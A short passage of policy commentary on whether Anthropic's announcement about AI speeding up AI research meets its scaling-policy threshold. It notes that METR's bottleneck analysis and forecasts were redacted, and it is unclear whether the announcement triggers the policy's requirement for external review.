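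The condition that the trend should lead to even greater acceleration also depends on forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, so readers can't check the strength of that evidence.

Anthropic has a good reason to rely on expected models, because benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier and a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But as Zinner points out, the filing leaves out which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, and when. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them.

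It is also unclear whether the announcement triggers the policy's requirement for outside review. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. But the announcement concerned the company's rate of progress and future models, and a day earlier Anthropic had placed its newest released model below the threshold.
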